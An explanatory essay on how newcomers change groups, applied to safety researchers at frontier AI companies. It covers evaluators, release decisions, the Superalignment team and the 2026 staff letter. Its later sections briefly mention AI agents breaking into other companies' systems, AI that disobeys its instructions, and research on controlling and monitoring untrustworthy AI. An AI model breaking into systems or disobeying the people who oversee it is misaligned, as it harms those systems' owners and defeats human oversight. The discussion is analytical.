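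Hansen (2007), in *Newcomer Innovation in Work-Teams*, used a similar task to study what teams expected of the future. After two shifts, teams received feedback meant to make them more or less optimistic about the third. A newcomer then proposed a new strategy, either assertively or not. Teams were more receptive when they were pessimistic and when the newcomer was assertive. Hansen and Levine published an article on the same two influences in 2009.

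Authority also helps newcomers change a group. The University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School describes an experiment in which 132 business students, in 44 teams of three, tried to maximize a simulated food truck's revenue. Midway through, half the teams got a new leader who had worked on the task with another team. These teams made bigger changes to their strategy than the teams that kept their leader. Most newcomers lack this authority and must persuade people who could ignore them.

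### Saying "we"

In 2005, Aimée Kane, Linda Argote and Levine examined whether groups would adopt a better routine from an outsider. Groups of students made paper sailboats on a small production line, and then a member moved to another group, bringing a different routine. Groups adopted the routine more often when they shared a wider identity with the newcomer. These groups also preferred superior routines to inferior ones, while groups without a shared identity tended to reject even a better routine.

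In *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential* (2010), Kane found that a shared identity mattered more when the advantages of a routine were hard to see. If people can't tell whether an idea is good, they seem to judge it by whether they trust its source.

A newcomer may create some of this feeling by choosing the right pronoun. Rink and Kane (2015), in *How newcomers influence group utilization of their knowledge*, compared newcomers who said "we" with newcomers who said "I" and "you". Groups accepted those who said "we" more readily and so made more use of the newcomers' knowledge. Kane and Rink (2016), in *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge*, asked whether this effect depends on how long the newcomer will stay.

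In their first experiment, 118 American undergraduates imagined working in a project group at a medical device company, where a newcomer proposed a better routine. The students rated how much they accepted the newcomer and whether they would try the routine. In the second, 183 students in 61 groups of three made sailboats in four-minute rounds. After three rounds, a newcomer working for the researchers replaced one member and proposed a routine with fewer folds. She said either "We should use this better routine" or "You should use this better routine."

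| | Newcomer said "we" | Newcomer said "I" and "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a permanent newcomer, out of 7 | 5.67 | 4.49 |
| Acceptance of a temporary newcomer, out of 7 | 3.09 | 3.99 |
| Groups that adopted a permanent newcomer's routine | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Groups that adopted a temporary newcomer's routine | 10 of 15 | 7 of 14 |

Saying "we" more than doubled a permanent newcomer's chances of having a proposal accepted. It made temporary newcomers less welcome in the first experiment, perhaps because it sounded presumptuous from someone about to leave. But the students' willingness to use a temporary newcomer's routine didn't depend on whether they accepted the person.

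Kane and Rink concluded that the choice of words matters more for permanent newcomers. Their first experiment supports this well, but the second supports it only weakly. In the second, using "we" raised adoption by 38 percentage points for permanent newcomers and 17 points for temporary ones. With about 15 groups in each condition, the 21-point difference between these effects could easily be due to chance (rough 95% confidence interval −27 to +69 points). The two kinds of newcomer also differed very little, since all of them worked for the same two rounds, or eight minutes, and the permanent ones just weren't expected to leave afterwards.

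### How often groups listen

Kane and Rink report that their 2013 review with two colleagues, which covered fifty years of research, found that groups seldom use what newcomers know. Exceptions include cases where the group has performed badly, where it cares little about the task, or where anyone can see the merits of the newcomer's idea.

*When nonstandard meets standard* reports that the same review also documented cases in which a newcomer's arrival made a group more creative. The two findings are compatible, because a newcomer can improve a group's thinking without persuading its members. The news site Silicon Canals summarizes a 2009 experiment by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale in which groups did better when their newcomer came from a different social group, though not because of the newcomer's ideas.

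Phlegar, del Rosario and colleagues published a much larger experiment in June 2026, with discouraging results. In each of 370 online teams, two people chatted for five minutes while a third watched a nature video. The three then had ten minutes to choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. The notes everyone received made the best applicant look like the worst, but one person had extra information that corrected this.

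Silicon Canals reports that 28.7% of teams chose the right applicant when one of the original pair held the extra information, but only 15% did when the newcomer held it. Choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time. In a pilot test, 75% of people who saw all the information chose correctly, so the information was good enough. Telling a member with the key information that they had scored highly on a (fake) test of insight had no detectable effect on the team's choice. Five minutes of chat was apparently enough to make the newcomer an outsider, though the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and strangers typing for ten minutes are a poor substitute for colleagues.

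Other recent studies are more encouraging. Hayashi (2023), in *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, ran two experiments with 231 psychology students, using conversational agents to stage the discussions. In the first, a newcomer with a new perspective shifted the majority's view more than a dissenter who had been there from the start. Groups may notice a newcomer's different view of a problem more easily than one extra fact the newcomer knows. Zhan, in *Learning From the Diverse Perspectives and Voice of Newcomers*, studied 160 teams and found that newcomers who spoke up improved their team's performance only in certain conditions, which depended on the newcomer, the team and the organization.

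### Goals the groups could not change

A newcomer to one of these experimental teams could not have been a role innovator, because the researchers had already decided the team's purpose.

| Experiment | Goal set by the researchers | What the newcomer offered |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Levine; Hansen | Monitor the planes | A new strategy |
| Kane, Argote and Levine; Kane and Rink's second experiment | Make paper sailboats | A new routine |
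| UNC Kenan-Flagler's food truck | Earn the most revenue | Leadership, with experience from another team |
| Phlegar and colleagues | Choose the best pilot | Missing information |

The sailboat experiment depended on newcomers accepting the task, so it could not test how groups respond when a newcomer questions their purpose. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation between newcomers and incumbents*, came a little closer by studying disagreements over how much each member should contribute to the group. But those disagreements are about what members owe one another, not what the group is trying to achieve.

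The same conditions may not help role innovators. Failure makes a group more open to new methods, but a role innovator often thinks the group is succeeding at the wrong thing. For example, staff on a ward that has gone six months without a fall have good reason to be pleased, even if their patients can no longer walk. A nurse who wants to change the ward's purpose has to persuade colleagues that their good record measures the wrong thing, which is harder than suggesting how to improve a bad record.

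The merits of a new purpose are also harder to demonstrate than those of a new method. A group can compare ways of folding a paper boat by counting the folds, but no quick trial can show whether a law firm ought to represent tenants. If Kane's finding about hidden merits extends to purposes, role innovators need a shared identity with their colleagues even more than content innovators do, even though they are disputing one of the things their colleagues share. This is speculation based on experiments on methods. Better evidence would have to come from real attempts to change an organization's purposes, including attempts by safety staff at AI companies.

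### Earning the right to differ

In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958), the psychologist Edwin Hollander tried to explain how leaders can both follow a group's norms and change them. He proposed that they do these things at different times. People who conform early on and are good at the group's work build up "idiosyncrasy credit", a store of good impressions that allows them to deviate later. Each deviation uses up some credit, and the group stops seeing someone who runs out as a member.

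In the landlords' firm, a new lawyer would earn credit by winning cases and keeping the hours that the partners expect. Reputation outside the firm and a pleasant manner would also help. The lawyer might then lose a little credit by skipping the golf tournament and much more by proposing that the firm represent tenants. Hollander also thought that people with plenty of credit lose less of it for the same offence, so a senior partner would lose less by making the same proposal.

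Hollander was describing how groups behave, but people have taken his theory as advice to conform first and dissent later. The evidence for that advice is mixed. In Hollander's 1960 experiment, a very competent member who followed the group's procedures at first and broke them later had more influence than one who broke them from the beginning. When Ralph Wahrman and M. D. Pugh repeated the experiment in 1972, early rule-breakers had more influence, although the other group members liked them less.

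Hollander also thought that high status gives people freedom from the norms that apply to everyone, but much less freedom to alter what others expect of their particular role. A respected lawyer may be able to come in late or dress badly without losing influence, but may still lose it by neglecting the landlords' cases. If so, credit helps newcomers least when they want to change what their role is for. The exception is a role in which people expect innovation. Hollander noted that a leader in such a role can lose status by playing safe.

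Hollander added that leaders who break with their role probably need the group to believe that they sincerely want to belong. This is difficult for someone with serious doubts about the organization. A lawyer who privately thinks the firm does harm might seem uncommitted if they admit it, but they could be found out if they fake enthusiasm. Kane and Rink's results on the use of "we" suggest that small signs of belonging may help, at least with proposals about methods.

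Hollander also simplified the theory by treating all members as if they had been in the group for the same length of time, preferably since it began. This limits how well it applies to real newcomers, whose colleagues have had years to build up credit. *How Newcomers Can Influence Established Groups* (Dean, 2009) advises newcomers to be cautious until they are well established. It also warns that those who try to speed up the process by criticizing their former group can look disloyal to any group.

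### People with two loyalties

In *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully (1995) described "tempered radicals", who are committed both to their organization and to a cause or community that may be at odds with its dominant culture. One example is a feminist executive in a company run by and for men. Unlike Hollander's conformist, who puts off dissent until the group will tolerate it, a tempered radical belongs and dissents at the same time.

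*Tempered Radicalism*, a CGO Insights briefing from Simmons University, describes how tempered radicals raise objections selectively, try out arguments on trusted colleagues, look for allies who also hide their commitments, and quietly change what they can. In its example, Elsa Jackson, a Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company, thought the company's advertisements insulted Caribbean women by showing them as housekeepers and nannies. She rehearsed her complaint with colleagues in another department before taking it to the advertising group. The company soon withdrew several campaigns, and the group recruited a woman of colour.

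Jennifer Donaldson, the only woman at her level in a medical equipment company, had to sit through meetings where the men shouted over one another. When they interrupted her, she said they could listen or stop wasting her time. The company's president thanked her and promised to run better meetings, and several men admitted they hated the shouting too. Donaldson had appealed to efficiency, a value the men already held.

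Both changes were content innovation by Schein's test. The cosmetics company still wanted its advertisements to sell cosmetics, and the equipment company still wanted its managers to reach decisions. The changes weren't radical, even if the motives behind them were. The framing that helped Donaldson would be much less useful to someone who thought the company should stop making its main product. Both women also held senior positions, so their cases don't show what a newcomer could do.

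Meyerson and Scully based their account on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own experience. These sources are good for learning what tempered radicals do, but they don't show how often tempered radicals succeed. To find that out, researchers would need to follow a group of them from the start, including those who resign or give up.

### Does conforming first change the newcomer's mind?

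Hollander's sequence depends on newcomers still wanting to dissent once they have the standing to do so. In Nicholson's terms, they plan to start with absorption and move to exploration by changing the job. But absorption may also remove their wish to change anything.

Newcomers who conform at first so that they can change a norm later may end up helping to maintain it. *Minority Influence in Organizations* reports a common finding that newcomers quickly adapt to a group's norms and values and side with its majority. CGO Insights warns that women in male-dominated companies may become less likely to press for broad changes as they learn to be insiders. Each time they pass a test of conformity, they also strengthen the norm behind it.

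Outward conformity can also affect private beliefs. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and a colleague offered students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while those paid $1 reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. A newcomer who drifts into agreement without a clear reason may therefore be more likely to come to believe the group's views than one who has decided to stay quiet until a particular date. But the experiment lasted about an hour, and years among likeable colleagues could have a different effect.

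Hollander's theory doesn't specify how much conformity a given amount of dissent requires, so newcomers can't know when they have conformed enough. They can always argue for waiting until after the next promotion. One woman in the briefing could not decide whether to lobby for on-site child care immediately, which might lose her a promotion, or wait until she was more senior, when it would perhaps be too late.

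These objections apply most strongly to people who conform in everything. In Hollander's account, people earn credit through competence as well as conformity, so a lawyer can earn it by winning cases without praising the firm's choice of clients. The lawyer could also conform on hours and dress while telling the partners early, and calmly, that the firm should represent tenants. This would use up some credit, but it would put the lawyer's view on record and make that view more awkward to abandon without a reason.

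In the theory, people can also hold a separate balance of credit in each group they belong to, which may help to explain how tempered radicals last. A lawyer who still volunteers at a tenants' charity has friends there who would notice, and mind, if the lawyer stopped having doubts about the firm. Their pressure can preserve mistaken doubts as well as sound ones, since the lawyer might keep a doubt just to please them.

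On balance, the advice to become good at a job before trying to change it is sound, but the advice to hide one's disagreement until then is much weaker. Nobody seems to have tested the two pieces of advice separately on newcomers who wanted to change a job's purpose. A fair test would compare newcomers who voiced their disagreement early with those who waited, looking at both what they achieved and what they still believed.

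### Newcomers who are not novices

In the experiments, an established group judges a stranger, but Revsbæk found that some newcomers at the Danish manufacturer had already worked with the people who hired them. Revsbæk attended the company's induction seminars, took its online courses, and objected to the assumption behind many such programmes that newcomers are insecure novices who need to learn how things are done.

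Members of a profession follow similar practices at different companies, so an experienced lawyer who changes employers may already know how the new legal department works. A lawyer hired by a former boss may also start with a good deal of Hollander's idiosyncrasy credit. The experiments exclude both advantages by design, so they may underestimate how much influence experienced recruits have.

According to Revsbæk, newcomers can innovate without intending to. A new lawyer who is only trying to learn the job might ask why each contract needs three signatures, and colleagues who cannot think of a reason might drop one of the signatures. Nobody in this example proposes anything, so an experiment that counts accepted proposals would miss this change.

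To encourage innovation, Revsbæk advises managers to involve newcomers in real work early and to give them tasks that are strategically important or new to the department. Colleagues have no established routine to defend when a task is new, which fits Choi and Levine's finding that teams resist change more when they chose their own strategy. The advice rests on Revsbæk's interpretation of a few cases, informed partly by personal experience as a newcomer, rather than on a comparison of different assignments. It also concerns change that managers already want, and a newcomer who disagrees with them about the job's purpose may never get such an assignment.

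## Which kind of innovation would a safety researcher need who doubts the company's strategy?

A safety researcher who doubts only the team's methods needs content innovation, and one who thinks the team's work serves the wrong purpose needs role innovation. Neither may be enough for a researcher who thinks the company should build frontier systems more slowly or not at all, because no single role controls company strategy. That researcher may have to change a role's purpose just to be heard on strategy, and may still lose the argument.

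### One evaluator, three doubts

Suppose an AI company hires an evaluator to find out whether its new models could help someone make a biological weapon. The manager describes the job like this: "Our evaluators give the people who decide on releases an accurate picture of how much each model could help an attacker."

The evaluator might doubt the existing tests because their multiple-choice questions about biology measure a model's knowledge but not its ability to guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. The evaluator replaces them with long practical exercises in which the model has to spot and correct a user's mistakes. This is content innovation because the people who decide on releases still get what the manager promised them, in a more accurate form.

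Another evaluator might be happy with the tests but think accurate results aren't enough, because executives with a launch date can release the model despite them. This evaluator wants a failed test to stop the release until the evaluators are satisfied. Evaluators would then make the release decision rather than just inform it, which is role innovation even if every test stays the same.

An evaluator might also think the company should train its next model much later, or never. The power to stop releases wouldn't achieve this, because the company could still train the model, use it internally to speed up its research, and release it once it passed.

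| What the evaluator doubts | What the evaluator wants | Type of response | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's methods | More realistic tests | Content innovation | Usually the team's manager |
| The job's purpose | A power to stop releases | Role innovation | Senior leadership |
| The company's strategy | Slower training, or none | Role innovation may help but isn't enough | Leadership and the board, and rival companies or governments if everyone is to slow down |

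Many people hold all three doubts at once and call them "concerns about safety". One way to separate them is to imagine fixing each problem in turn. An evaluator who would still be uneasy if the tests were perfect doubts more than the methods. If having the power to stop releases would not remove the unease either, the doubt is about strategy.

Joe Carlsmith had a doubt about his role's purpose as well as a larger one about the company's strategy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged an argument that most of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from systems that disobey their instructions, rather than from systems that follow bad ones. If so, even a perfect constitution for Claude would leave most of that risk. Carlsmith gave the argument some weight but thought work on the constitution was worth trying, and he listed other work at Anthropic that he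 might do instead. Moving to another job in the same company can settle a doubt about a role's purpose without any role innovation, but it can't settle a doubt about what the company is doing.

### Informing a release and deciding it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The second evaluator, a new hire who wants a veto, is asking for more power than the advisory group had under those rules.

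Job advertisements can blur the difference between informing decisions and making them. In OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing, the person hired would ensure that evaluation results "directly inform launch decisions". SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported that the job included determining when a model needed additional safeguards or limits on its deployment, which sounds more like deciding. An applicant who cares about the difference should ask what happens when evaluators and leadership disagree.

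Informing a decision can come close to making it, though, if the company has committed in advance to a specific action for a given result. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The leadership still judges what is sufficient, but an evaluator who finds that a model has crossed the threshold has ruled out releasing it as it stands. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, so the tests can have some effect even when no release is planned. However, requiring safeguards does not limit how fast the company trains its next model.

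Google DeepMind has a similar practice for some tests. Rohin Shah, who leads its artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety and alignment work, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that before any launch the company checks whether a model will help write suicide notes or incite violence, and doesn't launch if the results are bad enough. An evaluator elsewhere who wanted the same rule for biological weapons could cite this as a precedent. Managers may find it easier to extend a rule they already follow than to accept a new idea of what evaluators are for.

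### When the job is already to object

Some jobs exist to challenge other people's decisions. An internal auditor checks whether a company's controls work and reports the failures, often to a committee of the board. A new auditor who suspects that managers cut corners doesn't need to innovate, because doing the job thoroughly by the established methods will bring the suspicion to people who can act on it. Custodianship may also be enough for an evaluator whose written purpose is to contest releases that look unsafe.

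A few safety jobs touch on strategy. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* listing concerns the risks of AI that helps to build its successors. The work includes prototyping technical ways to verify that companies comply with possible future AI safety agreements. Someone who wants every company to slow down together could work towards this just by doing the job as described, since companies are unlikely to trust an agreement they can't check.

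But a role's written purpose may differ from the one people act on. If colleagues expect evaluators to find a way to approve each model on time, they will see an evaluator who takes the written purpose seriously as a rebel, even though whoever wrote the job description would see a custodian. Auditors get some protection from reporting to people other than those they audit. An evaluator has much less protection if they report to the executive responsible for the launch and own shares that would fall if it were delayed.

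Auditors also usually check whether a company follows its rules, and leave others to decide what business it should be in. A tobacco company's auditor can do flawless work for decades without reducing cigarette sales. Custodianship of a challenging role can therefore help a researcher who fears the company will break its own safety rules, but not one who thinks the company would be reckless even if it followed them all. The work on verification is a partial exception, but it will only matter if governments or companies agree to verification, and the researcher has little power to make that happen.

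Carlsmith suggested a broader version of the auditor's position. Because Anthropic's stated mission is roughly to do what is best for the world regarding AI, he thought every employee's job "in some sense" included stopping financial interests from making the company more dangerous. Employees can appeal to such a mission when they object to a decision, but the leadership can appeal to it too, and will usually believe that the mission requires the current strategy.

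### Do better methods prop up a doubted strategy?

Someone who takes a safety job to improve its methods may be helping the company do what they object to. Better tests reassure customers and regulators, and better training makes models more useful. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Many people consider it a safety technique because it makes models easier to control, but it also arguably sped up the whole field.

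Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, argued to Wiblin in July 2025 that safety research is probably bad if it doesn't improve a model at all, with some exceptions such as evaluations. His reasoning is that safety work aims to get models to do what people want, and customers will pay for that. He would ask whether a piece of work advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general.

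That is a good standard for someone who doubts only the methods. For someone who thinks the company is moving too fast, the gain in capabilities is a harm that may outweigh the gain in safety. Critics who tell engineers never to join a frontier company make this argument. They expect most of the safety work to enable or excuse building more powerful models, without solving the problem of controlling AI that is far more capable than people. They expect this even though they don't think the company will force safety staff to build those models.

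Evaluations could have the opposite effect, because a better test may reveal something that changes the strategy. A commenter on Carlsmith's post quoted Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organization Carlsmith had just left, on when he would stop if he ran an AI company. Karnofsky said he would want no part in continuing if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of trying to. If nobody could tell whether it was dangerous, he would ask what a pause might achieve, such as persuading governments to regulate or other companies to stop. At a company that followed this reasoning, an evaluator could change the strategy by finding clear evidence of such danger in a model nobody had been sure about. The evaluator would still be a content innovator, so a researcher who doubts the strategy doesn't always need role innovation.

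Evidence is more likely to change minds if it surprises people. Shah thinks the safety community puts too much emphasis on testing models before release, partly because models' abilities improve fairly smoothly and developers can predict them from the computing power and labour they put in. He thinks a model's tendency to misbehave can change much more between versions, since small changes in training may have large effects on it. If he is right, an evaluator who hopes to change minds should spend less time measuring models' abilities and more time measuring how they tend to behave.

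Which effect is larger depends mainly on how the company responds to bad results. If it would have released the model anyway, better tests give it more reassurance when the results are good and don't hold it back when they are bad. The evaluator could ask which results would have stopped the last release. If nobody can name any, the tests are probably supporting the strategy.

### The case for joining and the case against

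Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He believed leading AI companies can do some useful things better than others can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the most advanced models and sharing the evidence. He expected these benefits to outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race.

He added that he might have joined even if he had thought the company harmful. He wrote that, to a first approximation, employees should expect to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing. But a particular person's work can have the opposite effect, and he thought this was true of several safety researchers at companies he considered worse than Anthropic.

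Some people who want to slow AI development argue that they should work outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith replied that companies can promote restraint, for instance by supporting suitable regulation, and that slowing down is useful largely because it gives researchers time to make AI safe, which someone has to work on. However, he was also wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing something that would cripple its business, as slowing its training programme unilaterally probably would. His argument therefore supports joining to do safety research more than joining in the hope of slowing the company down.

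The advice from 80,000 Hours is similar. It says some safety, governance and security jobs at these companies are probably among the most valuable anywhere. Protecting a powerful model from theft, for example, is likely to help however responsible the company is. It recommends avoiding most other jobs, which mainly speed up progress, unless the applicant trusts the company a great deal. It also says a wish to influence the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, although it can be a bonus.

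Shah is more enthusiastic. Wiblin quotes him as calling the companies' own safety teams "probably the biggest force" in the technical side of making AI safe. But Shah thinks catastrophically bad goals in AI are only plausible enough to work on, not what he expects by default. Someone who thinks disaster is likely at the present pace has less reason to follow his recommendation, because they would expect faster progress to do more harm than he does.

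The critics who advise against joining don't believe that anyone who starts now will be able to slow development from the inside. A company that stopped training new models would lose its investors, so it could not stop for long, even on the advice of safety staff it respected. Employees also have limited credibility with their managers, and objecting uses some of it up, so they always have a reason to put off an objection. The critics recommend policy work and independent research instead.

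Other people reply that outside research is wasted if nobody inside the companies can apply it. The critics think ordinary engineers could apply a method that worked. Shah's experience partly supports both sides. The outside research he found most useful came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies "AI control", or ways of preventing harm from AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Its work influenced how his team plans to monitor Google DeepMind's models, so outsiders can change a company's methods. But the team already intended to monitor the models and had people who knew how to use Redwood's work.

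Joining can also have effects beyond the job. Carlsmith accepted that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the people who worry about AI safety, which could lead to groupthink and make them less willing to criticize the company. He also worried that joining would look like an endorsement, and wrote the post partly to show how limited his endorsement was. One reader suggested that employees who shared his views should press Anthropic's policy team to express them to lawmakers. This would be an attempt to influence the company's strategy from inside, without changing the purpose of anyone's role.

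### What to ask before accepting

The influences in Nicholson's theory suggest what an applicant who doubts the company's strategy should find out. *Role innovation in the world of work* linked discretion to innovation among managers, but an applicant needs to know what the discretion covers. An evaluator may be free to design any test but have no say in what happens to the results. The applicant can ask separately who can change the tests, who can stop a release, and who sets the pace of training, and whether the person in this job ever meets whoever sets that pace.

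Even a researcher's freedom over methods can be limited. Shah told Wiblin that a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed and fluency in many languages, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage something else. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. His team already has plenty of ideas, so it increasingly wants people who will "do the obvious thing and land it". An applicant with a brilliant new method might be less useful there than one who can get a familiar method into the product.

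Nanda's account to Wiblin is more encouraging about changing methods, though not about changing strategy. He said that because everyone is busy, large companies overlook many improvements that nobody would oppose, and that decision makers find it much easier to accept code that somebody has already written. He also said that a few senior people deal with the rest of the organization on safety, while most of the team does research that supports them. A new recruit should ask who those senior people are and whether they share the recruit's doubts. If they don't, good research may only strengthen the case for a strategy the recruit opposes.

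Applicants can sometimes negotiate discretion before they start. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval to publish about his work there, but could otherwise write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that being unable to do roughly as much public writing as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Applicants should also get the purpose of the job in writing, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles.

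If the role is so novel that the applicant will have to learn a lot from people who don't share the doubt, the applicant needs ways to keep an independent view. Carlsmith had published many of his views before he joined, and planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently. He declined to promise that his views would not move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't only talk to people whose incomes depend on its success.

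Nanda admitted that he finds it hard to keep a very different outlook from the people around him. He advised anyone who finds it at least as hard not to join a company that cares less about safety, though those companies may need dissenters most.

A strong desire for control can make a job with little discretion frustrating, as it did for the student nurses in *Mismatches in work role transitions*. An evaluator who wants to control the company's pace but controls only a set of biology tests is in much the same position. Nanda thought that people do better in such places if they can work without daily frustration alongside colleagues they disagree with on important matters. Applicants might ask themselves whether the job would still be worth doing if the strategy never changed, because if it wouldn't, they are relying on the outcome they can influence least.

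### A break-even calculation

An evaluator with limited time may have to choose between a small change that will probably succeed and a large one that probably won't. Suppose the evaluator can spend a year either improving the tests or campaigning for the power to stop releases, and measures the benefits in points of reduced risk. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team has a 60% chance of adopting the better tests, which would be worth 5 points, so working on them is worth 3 points on average. The power to stop releases would be worth 60 points, so campaigning for it is equally good if the campaign has a 5% chance of success.

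A failed campaign probably does harm, because managers may start to see the evaluator's results as part of the campaign. If failure subtracts 2 points, the plans are equal when 60*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3, so *p* rises to about 8%.

The benefit may also depend on the company's strategy. Suppose only 10 of the 60 points come from stopping dangerous releases, and the other 50 come only if the leadership also slows down training. If there is a one in five chance that it would do so after granting the power, a successful campaign is worth 10 + (0.2 × 50), or 20 points.

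| Assumptions | Chance of success the campaign needs |
|---|---|
| Success is worth 60 points and failure costs nothing | 5% |
| Success is worth 60 points and failure costs 2 | 8% |
| Success is worth 20 points, because most of the benefit also needs a change of strategy, and failure costs 2 | 23% |

So far the evaluator has compared two plans inside the company. Suppose a job testing models at a nonprofit would be worth 2 points, and that working for the company does 2 points of harm whatever the evaluator does there, because it makes the strategy easier to continue. If success is worth 60 points, failure loses 2, and the chance of success is 9%, the campaign is worth about 3.6 points, more than the 3 points from better tests. Subtracting the harm of helping the company leaves only 1.6, so the evaluator should take the nonprofit job even though the campaign is the better of the two plans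 inside the company.

The evaluator could also improve the tests first and campaign later. Suppose the trust this earns would raise the campaign's chance of success from 6% to 12%, but there is a one in three chance that the evaluator will have stopped wanting the power by then. The overall chance of success is then 8%, so waiting adds two percentage points instead of six.

Hardly anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance by thinking about it, and people who want a job have a reason to guess high. A safer method is to work out how likely success must be for the plan to be worthwhile, then look for people in similar jobs who have managed something comparable. The calculation also leaves out whether it is wrong to take part in something harmful. 80,000 Hours points out that there is "a strong common-sense moral case" for not doing harmful work oneself, even if someone else would do it anyway.

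## What have safety staff changed at AI companies: methods, purposes or strategy?

Safety staff have often changed how AI companies build and test their models, but there is little public evidence that they have changed a company's strategy by themselves. Executives announced the biggest moves towards caution in the second half of 2026, mostly after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Many staff had wanted similar changes, so it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

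### The Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's alignment research since 2021.

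The team produced new methods. People may one day have to supervise AI that understands a task better than they do. Nobody can test this directly yet, so the team had a weak model supervise a strong one instead. The team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, mistakes included. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and after some changes to the training it usually performed language tasks at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It still did worse than it could have with good supervision.

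Leike wanted to change OpenAI's priorities as well as its methods. When he and Sutskever left in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time. He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI never supplied the fifth of its computing power that it had promised.

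Leike's team was short of computing power, and every chip that went to safety research was one OpenAI couldn't use to train or run a product. His doubt was therefore about strategy rather than methods. He didn't need role innovation, because OpenAI had already given his team the purpose he wanted. He could choose the team's methods, but other people decided how much of the company's resources it got.

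Sutskever had more formal power, as a member of the board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour, so this wasn't simply a dispute about safety. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff wanted the old leadership back, and even a board can do little with a company whose staff are about to leave.

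OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders left, and moved its researchers to other groups. Two later teams with broad purposes also closed. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission to staff and the public, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI still has an alignment team that works directly on its models. A team may be easier to cut when no product depends on its work, but three closures at a company that reorganizes often are weak evidence for this.

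The Superalignment team's central plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI that would do safety research. The method outlasted the team, but its purpose widened to include making models more capable. In *The AI policy window is open*, published in September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), described the company's aim as automated researchers that advance "both deep learning and alignment" under human supervision.

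Leike moved to Anthropic, whose view of the work was closer to his own, as the lawyers did when they left private practice for neighbourhood offices. Such a move may be easier than persuading the old employer to change its approach.

### A letter that a chief executive could sign

On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which the models' abilities could grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of employees backing it had passed 1,200 by the next day.

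The signatories first addressed a government, one of the parties that would have to agree to an industry-wide slowdown, and did not ask any company to slow down. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to do it together.

This made the letter easy for leaders to support. Its signatories included Leike, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen. A junior researcher who signs the same letter as company leaders uses very little of Hollander's idiosyncrasy credit. A letter asking Anthropic or OpenAI to stop training would have used more of this credit and been better evidence of what staff can achieve against their leaders' wishes.

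John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a more modest reason for signing. He thought the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown may not know whether colleagues agree. After the letter, the researcher knows that many do, and those colleagues know it too. That could make the next objection easier to raise, though the effect would be hard to trace in any company's decisions.

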